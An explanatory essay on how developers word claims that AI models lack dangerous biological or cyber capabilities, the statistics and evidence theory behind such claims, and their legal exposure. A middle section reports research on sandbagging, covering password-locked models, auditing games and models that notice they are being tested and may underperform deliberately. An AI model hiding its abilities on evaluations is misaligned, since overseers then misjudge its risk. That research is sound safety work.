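# Legal liability for claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

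## What does it mean to say that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Often a company concludes that a model lacks such an ability, or has too little of it to cross a stated threshold, and publishes that conclusion, called an absence claim, when it releases the model. No test can show directly that an ability is absent, so the developer can report only that it looked for the ability and did not find it. If the claim is false, that may come out only after people have relied on it, when a user or a better-equipped tester gets the model to demonstrate the ability. Legal liability for absence claims concerns what happens to the developer when a claim proves false, and how the prospect of liability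 changes what developers are willing to write.

### One claim, taken apart

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, contains a typical absence claim: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." A reader learns very little from this sentence alone, because the definitions and test results that give it meaning are elsewhere in the card.

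A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and acting on the results, requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has levels named High and Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level, CB-1, covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using weapons of a known type. The higher level, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, at every stage from designing a chemical or biological agent to deploying it.

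The threshold therefore concerns whether a model can replace an expert for a funded team, which is a good deal more than assisting one. A model below it is not necessarily harmless. In June 2026 Anthropic also placed the previous model, Mythos 5, below CB-2, while writing that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", the kind of user the threshold assumes. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over what other tools would allow. Anthropic added that placing Mythos 5 below the threshold was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

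Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all the company's models, has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Two claims that use the same label may therefore refer to different thresholds if they were made some months apart.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it will agree to do in ordinary use. Some of the evaluations behind the CB-2 claim were automated, such as a challenge in modelling and designing RNA sequences, on which Anthropic compared the model with 57 human participants. In others, specialists in virology and in chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2. Two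 chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

One tabletop exercise produced some evidence against the claim. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease and three did not, yet the graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. It bases its determination on other weaknesses in the model, which produced few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. That is a reasonable interpretation of mixed evidence,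 but no single score settles the question. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that most of the determination depends on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on the chemical side.

A claim that a model lacks a capability is also a claim about how hard the testers tried to find it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Anthropic's human testers generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had web search and research tools but not the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. Even so, a group of in-house science fellows found that they had to rely on their own expertise to frame questions that drew out anything useful, so a different group might have drawn out more or less.

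The last component is the date. The claim is about one model, tested with the tools and know-how of the summer of 2026. By November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and made a new CB-2 claim for it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his regular reviews of system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it. The results he quotes are hard to interpret. No report in the expert exercise scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, which looks reassuring. But the graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which looks less reassuring.

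A bounded claim is an absence claim that states the task, the tests, the effort spent, the assumed user and the date, so that others can check it. The claim about Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close. Its most obvious omission is the result that would have made Anthropic decide the other way.

### Why developers make these claims

A developer whose model stays below a capability threshold has fewer protections to build before release, so it can ship sooner, and it turns fewer customers away. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced both the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and a significant strengthening of its protections against harmful cyber actions. Such protections can also restrict legitimate customers. Anthropic says that the automated filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity work, and it gives direct access to Mythos 5.1,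 the same model with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), OpenAI treated the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex as High capability in biology and released it with the full set of safeguards for that level. It placed the model below High in cybersecurity and continued its existing safety training and monitoring there.

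A developer may still restrict a model after concluding that it lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to some biological research abilities in Mythos 5.1 even after deciding that the model fell short of CB-2. A developer can also apply safeguards without deciding whether the model has the capability, and it then has much less reason to make a definite claim either way.

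### The ladder of wordings

Developers who say that a model lacks a dangerous capability take on very different amounts of risk depending on how they word the claim. A simple way to compare wordings is to imagine that someone gets the same model to do the dangerous thing a year after release, and then check each wording against that result.

The strongest claim is an unqualified statement that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic came close to making one about the automation of research when it wrote that Mythos 5.1 is "not close to substituting for" the company's own research scientists and engineers. A convincing demonstration of the model doing a senior researcher's job would contradict that statement. Anthropic also gave a more measurable reason, that it had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. This gave critics something definite to dispute.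 When the company again found that the threshold had not been crossed, this time for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz objected that METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and potentially as much as 3.

A developer makes a weaker claim when it says only that a model falls below the developer's own threshold. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". It defines High as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A later attack contradicts the claim only if it fits that definition, and OpenAI could argue that the target was not hardened or that the model could not succeed regularly. OpenAI tested the model on professional hacking puzzles, with 16 attempts at each, on real flaws in web applications, and on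 multi-step attacks in a simulated network. It considered good results on all three necessary for High status but not sufficient, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice an intruder. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided that the model fell short of High because it lacked the required consistency. Since consistency is a matter of degree, a single serious incident might not disprove the claim.

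The formula is still in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that Sol, one of two models released together that November, "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement. The other, Astra, does reach it, which gives readers a comparison that most threshold claims lack.

Developers sometimes combine a claim about a model with a report of its test results. OpenAI placed its GPT-5.6 models below Critical in cybersecurity and explained that in tests they "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical is that a model can devise and execute novel attacks of this kind when given only a high-level goal. If a user later got GPT-5.6 to do this, the claim that it was below Critical would be wrong, but the report of the test results would still be true.

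The statement "we found no evidence" describes what a developer found rather than what its model can do. It is a hedged claim, an absence claim weakened so that later discovery need not contradict it. The standard example is in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, where OpenAI wrote that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. If a novice later caused such harm with the model's help, that would not contradict the sentence, which describes only what OpenAI knew in August 2025. To contradict it, someone would have to show, probably from the company's files, that OpenAI already had definitive evidence. The company could have held a good deal of suggestive evidence and the sentence would still be true. OpenAI had used the same sentence a month earlier about another product, ChatGPT agent, so it can convey little about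 either one. Still, it would be unfair to call the wording a dodge, because in both cases OpenAI treated the system as High capability as a precaution and activated the safeguards.

The phrase "cannot rule out" ranks lower still. In a 2026 announcement, OpenAI said that test results and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This is more a warning than a claim of absence. No later observation of the model could show it to be wrong, because the developer was right to worry if the capability surfaces and was being careful if it never does.

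Developers do not always express the same degree of confidence about a capability throughout a document. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. Later it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and after the test results it writes that the model's abilities "may cross" it. The safeguards are the same under all three wordings. A reader who wanted to hold the company to its position would first have to decide which wording to treat as that position.

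At the lowest level, a developer makes no claim. Anthropic notes in the same card that when it already has the relevant protections in place, it "may spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of testers' time. It also leaves no statement that a later discovery could contradict, though some laws cover misleading omissions as well as false statements.

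### Claims about safeguards and about procedure

Two other kinds of statement appear in the same documents and are easy to confuse with absence claims. The first is that the developer's protections will stop misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) illustrates the difference, because the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos. The model has the same capabilities under both names, but the claim that filters block misuse can be true only of Fable.

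A jailbreak, a way of getting past the protections, would contradict a safeguard claim. Developers hedge these claims too, as Anthropic did when it wrote of Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Safeguards can also change within days. SecureBio, an outside tester, examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, some with protections removed. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the biological filters off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After hearing of this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, though a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

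An outsider needs different evidence to check a claim that a capability is absent than to check a claim that safeguards are adequate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, lists the two kinds of claim separately. To check a statement that outside testers found no uplift above a threshold, a reader needs the test protocol, its scope, and the threshold with the reasons for it. To check a statement that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts, the reader needs the attempts and the scoring rules. Developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold, according to the paper, so absence claims are among the hardest to check from outside.

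The other kind of statement is about procedure. When OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2-Codex "was evaluated under our Preparedness Framework", it makes a claim about its own conduct, which can be refuted by showing that the company skipped a step. Such a claim is easier for a lawyer to prove or disprove than one about a model's abilities. Some of these procedures are now tied to legislation. Anthropic, for example, maintains a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. But a developer can run every test that its framework requires and still miss the capability, so its claim about procedure can be true even when its claim that the model lacks the capability is false.

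## How much can tests show about what a model cannot do?

Testers can miss a capability because they made too few attempts or used a flawed method. They can use statistics to work out how many attempts they need. Statistics helps much less with flawed methods, which cause most of the problems with claims that a model lacks a capability.

### What 300 failures are worth

Suppose testers give a model a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. This is a null result, a test outcome in which the capability did not appear. The model might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, we reject any value of r that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value we cannot reject is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

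After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes, and a single user who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of at least one. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before finding out.

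Many tests involve far fewer attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex 16 attempts at each of its hacking puzzles, and a model that fails a puzzle 16 times may still have a success rate of up to 17% on it. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut is a little rough for small numbers.) METR gives a model six runs at each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that fails all six may still have a success rate of up to 39%.

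Six failures on each of 50 tasks should not be counted as 300 independent trials, because a model's results on repeated attempts at the same task tend to be similar. When METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always fails shows very little about how it would do on a different one.

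Variety therefore matters more than repetition. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies, although the aim there is to show that a model rarely fails, not that it rarely succeeds. METR added that the share of broken or unfair tasks would have to be well under 1% to keep them from dominating the result.

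The 3/n bound also holds only for the elicitation methods the testers used. If 300 attempts without web search all fail, the bound applies only to the success rate without web search. It does not limit the success rate of someone with better tools, more patience or a better idea of what to ask.

### From a null result to a probability

Someone who reads a claim that a model lacks a capability wants to know how likely the model is to have it anyway. This depends on the test's sensitivity, s, which is the chance that the test finds the capability if the model has it. It also depends on p, the probability that a reasonable person would have given, before the test, to the model having the capability.

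A null result can come about in two ways. The model may have the capability and the test may miss it, which has probability p(1 − s). Or the model may lack the capability, which has probability 1 − p, assuming that the test never detects an ability that is not there. The chance q that the capability is present after a null result is the share of the total that comes from misses:

q = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

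If 300 of 1,000 models have the capability, a test with a sensitivity of 50% detects it in 150 of them and misses it in the other 150. The test also finds nothing in the 700 models that lack the capability. So 850 models have a null result, and 150 of those, or 17.6%, have the capability.

| Test sensitivity | Chance the capability remains, starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.5% | 54.5% |
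| 50% | 17.6% | 42.9% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 13.0% |

The starting figure of 30% is only an illustration, but the table shows that a weak test barely changes the estimate. With a sensitivity of 20%, a negative result lowers it from 30% to 25.5%. Lowering it below 5% requires a sensitivity of about 88%.

The right-hand column matters because the starting probability rises as models improve. A developer that repeats last year's tests on a newer model and gets the same null result therefore has less support for making the same claim.

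A second test helps if it has different weaknesses. If two tests each had a sensitivity of 50% and missed for unrelated reasons, both would miss a capability only a quarter of the time, which would lower q from 17.6% to 9.7%. If both miss for the same reason, such as neither giving the model the right tools, the second test adds nothing.

Sensitivity is very hard to measure. The direct way would be to run the test on models already known to have the capability and count how many it detects, but no such set of models exists for the most dangerous capabilities.

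### Why tests miss things

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do under better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on certain multi-step tasks. The study also audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering reported whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on.

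Small shortfalls in testing can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test set-up each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and the losses multiply, only 39% is left. They acknowledge that in practice one feature can make up for another. Their figures also describe academic research. A developer testing its own newest model has better access and more computing power than most academics, so its shortfall is probably smaller, though no one knows by how much.

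A null result is much more useful when it comes with a description of the effort behind it. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios from start to finish. Irregular ran the model with web search, at a very high reasoning setting, and allowed up to 1,000 tool calls per run. The model scored 86% on narrower network security tasks and 72% on finding and exploiting software flaws, so its weakness lay in sustaining a long operation. But Irregular does not give the number of scenarios or runs, so a reader cannot work out even the 3/n bound. It also ran the older comparison models in a different software framework, which makes its finding that all three models are about equally capable harder to interpret.

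Testers can't test a model by having it help release a pathogen, so they also have to use stand-ins such as exam questions, simulated networks and harmless laboratory work. If a stand-in is easier than the real task, the test overstates the danger. METR's tasks, for example, have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found in follow-up work that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work. A test can also understate the danger if the model lacks something a real attacker would have, such as months of time or a knowledgeable partner.

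Testing a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, may not stop refusals from hiding an ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model out of open refusals may leave it giving worse answers than it could, which a tester would easily mistake for ignorance.

Some models can now tell when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Apollo was studying the model's conduct, not its abilities, but a model that recognises a test of its abilities could also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

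The last difficulty is that a model can become more capable after testing, even if its weights (the numbers that training produces) stay the same, as people build better tools around it and learn better ways to prompt it. A claim that the model "cannot" do something also covers its use with those future tools, which nobody could have tested. If the weights are downloadable, users can also retrain the model.

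### Planting a capability and looking for it

Researchers who lack a collection of dangerous models to test can make harmless substitutes. They take a model that can do some ordinary task, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and check whether testers without the password can recover the ability. Because the researchers know the model has the ability, they can see what each kind of testing misses.

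*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), an early experiment of this kind, found that further training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted subject area. When testers had no demonstrations but could judge the quality of an answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, often worked too, though less reliably.

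Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set a harder test in which one team tried to mislead another. The first team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and gave some of the five odd but harmless behaviors to mislead the testers. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging.

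The testers then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. An improvement therefore did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That second result, though, supports an absence claim better than it first appears to. For a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous, what the model can do matters more than whether it was concealing it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Prompting alone was unreliable, so a developer that only prompts its model has a much weaker basis for an absence claim than one that also trains it.

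I would be cautious about carrying the good result over to real dangerous capabilities. 

The testers could take their demonstrations from a stronger model, but a developer testing the world's most capable model could not. For a task that nobody has yet done, such as designing a new kind of weapon, there may be no correct demonstration. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models had not been holding back, did not work, a less encouraging result than the one from 2024. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. They also decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of testers, so their experiment gives no value for s.

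### The search for biological uplift

Claims about biological weapons usually concern uplift, which testers can measure only by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI each published such a study in early 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Both studies covered only planning and finding information, so they did not show whether a model helps someone carry out the laboratory work.

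In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received only safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours of training on using language models.

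The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference between the groups.

No one could truthfully report that the trial had shown that the models had no effect on the success rate. Only nine people finished, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the success rate more often than not.

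The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it makes better use of the data.

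The participants may also have been poor at eliciting the models' capabilities. They struggled to get correct genetic sequences out of the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which is a clearer sign of the same problem. Even so, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet.

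The two studies' results are compatible because they tested different kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on tasks done on a computer, while Hong and colleagues found hardly any on tasks that needed steady hands and sterile equipment. A bounded claim has to name the task, because "Models give novices no meaningful help with biology" would be false for the first kind and unproven for the second.

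Expert opinion has moved since 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a high level of biological risk. That change is mainly about newer models, and it does not show that the null results of 2024 were wrong about the models tested then. The two 2026 studies differ largely because they used different tasks. Showing that the original claim was false would require someone to return to an old model with better elicitation and find the capability that the first testers missed, and nobody did this in either case.

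### When models pass everything

For a long time, developers had a simpler way to support a claim that a model lacked a dangerous capability. They chose a test easier than the dangerous task, so any model capable of the task should also pass the test. If the model failed, they could be fairly confident that it lacked the capability. OpenAI followed this logic when it treated good results on its cybersecurity tests as necessary but not sufficient for High status.

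The method can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails the test. A model that passes may or may not have the capability, so the developer has learned little. Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of what they can do.

METR's experience shows how quickly tests can become too easy to measure a model's limits. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model should complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its newly enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says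 it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

For a claim that a model lacks a capability, the upper end of the estimated range matters most. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay that a METR staff member wrote in a personal capacity, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. The best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper limit was 60 hours. That measurement would not have supported a claim that the model could not handle a week's work.

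The essay also describes what Anthropic did when Opus 4.6 reached the top of the company's tests for automating AI research. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no. They may well have been right, and people who work with a model every day know things about it that a test does not capture. But outsiders cannot check this judgement, and they have some reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees.

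Harder tests are possible but expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, just to establish how long the tasks take, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models may also saturate a new test before it is finished. Human trials are even slower. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month that METR added Opus 4.6 to its results. The essay's author expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no score on a test from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

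METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did poorly where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. So the best models still fail at some tasks. But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

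### A lower bound where the claim needs an upper one

Bengio and colleagues write that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". They explain that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. If testers get a model to complete half of an attack, it can do at least that much. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs an upper bound, which is a level the model will not exceed whoever is using it. Established methods cannot provide that bound with high confidence.

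A null result from a demanding test, with refusals removed and further training allowed, should still lower anyone's estimate of the danger, and the formula for q gives an idea of how far. Such a result can support a bounded claim, but not an unqualified claim that the model lacks the capability. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the contributors to the Singapore Consensus, so those companies would find it awkward to argue later that they did not know how large the difference between these claims was.

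## What does disclosure theory predict when the good news is an absence?

A developer knows much better than its readers how hard it searched for a dangerous capability. Economists have long studied this kind of imbalance, mostly between sellers and buyers. Disclosure theory asks when the better-informed side will reveal what it knows. Its central result is that sellers with decent goods will show them and buyers will infer that silent sellers have worse ones, so no law has to require disclosure. But this result depends on sellers being able to prove what they say. A developer cannot prove that its model lacks a capability, though a penalty for false claims can sometimes substitute for proof.

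### How silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can stay silent about it, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number. This result holds even though Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, which makes the temptation to hide bad news as strong as possible.

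Suppose that five AI developers each hold an unforgeable certificate stating the chance that their model has some dangerous capability. The chances are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and customers prefer a lower number. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, 30%, for each of them. The developers at 10% and 20% do better by showing their certificates. Customers then know that the silent ones average 40%, so the developer at 30% shows its certificate too. That leaves an average of 45%, and the developer at 40% follows. Only the developer at 50% is left, and customers can infer its number from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Listeners treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst types disclose.

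Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never accepts a lower valuation than full disclosure would bring, and buyers never value a product below what the data justify. Buyers who reason correctly are also right on average, so they can't overvalue some products without undervaluing others. Since they never undervalue a product, they never overvalue one either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding data.

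In a variation, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A reader could treat a system card the same way. If a developer ran 40 tests and described the ten most reassuring, the other 30 presumably look no better than the least reassuring of those ten. But the reader can only infer this if they know the developer ran 40 tests, which the developer need not disclose.

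### What the argument takes for granted

Unravelling happens only if listeners know that the speaker has the information. The speaker also needs hard evidence, meaning evidence the speaker could not produce if the claim were false. Disclosure must cost little or nothing, and listeners must assume the worst when they hear nothing. Milgrom pointed out that his own model made a strong assumption, that the buyer could in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

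*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models how unravelling stops early when disclosure is costly or when investors are unsure whether a company's manager has any information. In both cases, the manager discloses only news that is good enough. Suppose that showing a certificate costs each of the five developers as much as seven extra percentage points of perceived risk. The developer at 40% would in effect end up at 47% by disclosing, so it does better by staying silent and letting customers assume 45%.

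The tests needed to support an absence claim are expensive, and a detailed protocol for testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen might itself help them do so. The number of capabilities that a developer could deny is also unlimited. Grossman noticed a similar problem with houses, which have so many possible defects that certifying every part as sound would cost far more than reporting the defects the seller knows about. He thought disclosure laws were presumably meant to solve this problem. He also feared that under a broad duty to disclose everything important, fear of being sued would lead sellers to publish so much that buyers could no longer tell good products from bad.

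Cost is a familiar obstacle, and one that money can reduce. The lack of hard evidence is a more serious problem for absence claims.

### No document proves an absence

Sometimes a claim can't be checked because its wording is too vague. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient can check the doctor's medical school or malpractice suits, but can't check this claim because "best" is undefined. A claim that a model gives "no meaningful help" towards a weapon has the same problem. A developer can fix this by defining a precise threshold, but it still has to show that the model falls below it.

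*Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004) models what two parties to a contract can prove in court. Each may bring documents, and which documents exist depends on what happened. For example, a debtor who has repaid a loan can produce a receipt or a cancelled cheque. Whether or not she has repaid it, she can find a friend to testify that she has. Bull and Watson call a document available in every situation "cheap" and any other document "hard evidence". The cheque is positive evidence of payment. Its absence is negative evidence that she did not pay, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether she would have produced the cheque if she had it.

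The same exercise for an AI developer gives the following table. It assumes that nobody forges documents.

| What the developer can produce | Model lacks the capability, weak test | Model lacks it, thorough test | Model has it, weak test missed it | Model has it, thorough test missed it | Model has it, test found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report of some failed attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
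| A full log of a thorough search that found nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A transcript of the model doing the task | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A report of some failed attempts is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because even a developer that has found the capability can usually point to other attempts that failed. The full log is hard evidence of how the developer searched, but it doesn't prove the capability is absent, since a developer whose thorough test missed the capability would have an identical log. Only a transcript of the model showing the capability settles the question, and such a transcript exists only if a test elicited the capability. Any document that the developer of a safe model can disclose could therefore also come from the developer of a dangerous model whose test missed the capability.

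A bounded claim fits this pattern of evidence better than a flat one. A developer can prove which tests it ran and how much effort it put in, and a careless rival cannot produce the same log. Readers then have to judge how likely such a search was to miss something.

Bull and Watson also prove that a court can enforce a contract that pays a party more in situation A than in situation B only if that party has positive evidence of A or the other party has positive evidence of B. For AI, this means that no scheme can reward a developer for its model's lack of a capability based on the developer's documents alone. The scheme also needs an opponent who could produce the transcript if the model had the capability, so a safe developer's reward depends on its critics having tried to prove it wrong and failed.

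Other theorists have found that opponents can make up for a lack of proof. Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games* studies people who try to persuade a decision-maker, in settings such as trials, lobbying and advertising, but can prove only some of what they say. The later version, *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), shows that the decision-maker can still reach the truth with surprisingly little proof if the speakers have conflicting interests. However, it assumes that all the speakers are informed. A rival company has a strong reason to expose a competitor's false claim, but it may know less than the developer about what the model can do, because it normally has access only to the released model, with its refusals and filters in place.

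Timing is also a problem. In Bull and Watson's model, both parties know what happened, and all the documents already exist when they go to court. But a transcript showing a dangerous capability exists only after someone has gotten the model to display it, perhaps years after the developer made its claim.

A court could in principle avoid the problem by ordering developers to hand over whatever they have. Bull and Watson show that if courts could enforce every legitimate request for documents, the difference between positive and negative evidence would no longer matter. But when a developer replies that it has no transcript of its model designing a pathogen, the court cannot tell whether the developer is hiding one or none exists. Requests work better when the court knows that a document must exist. If a developer says it ran a test, for example, it should have the logs.

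US courts sometimes draw conclusions from missing evidence, though Bull and Watson note that they generally give it less weight. In *State v. Simons*, the state accused a man of selling spirits without a licence and brought no evidence that he lacked one. The court inferred that he had no licence because he failed to produce it. For absence claims, the useful evidence is silence from critics. If hundreds of skilled people had good access to a model and were offered a large reward for making it do the dangerous task, a year without a demonstration would be some evidence that it lacked the capability. Silence from criminals would be very little evidence, because a criminal who had found the capability would want to keep it secret.

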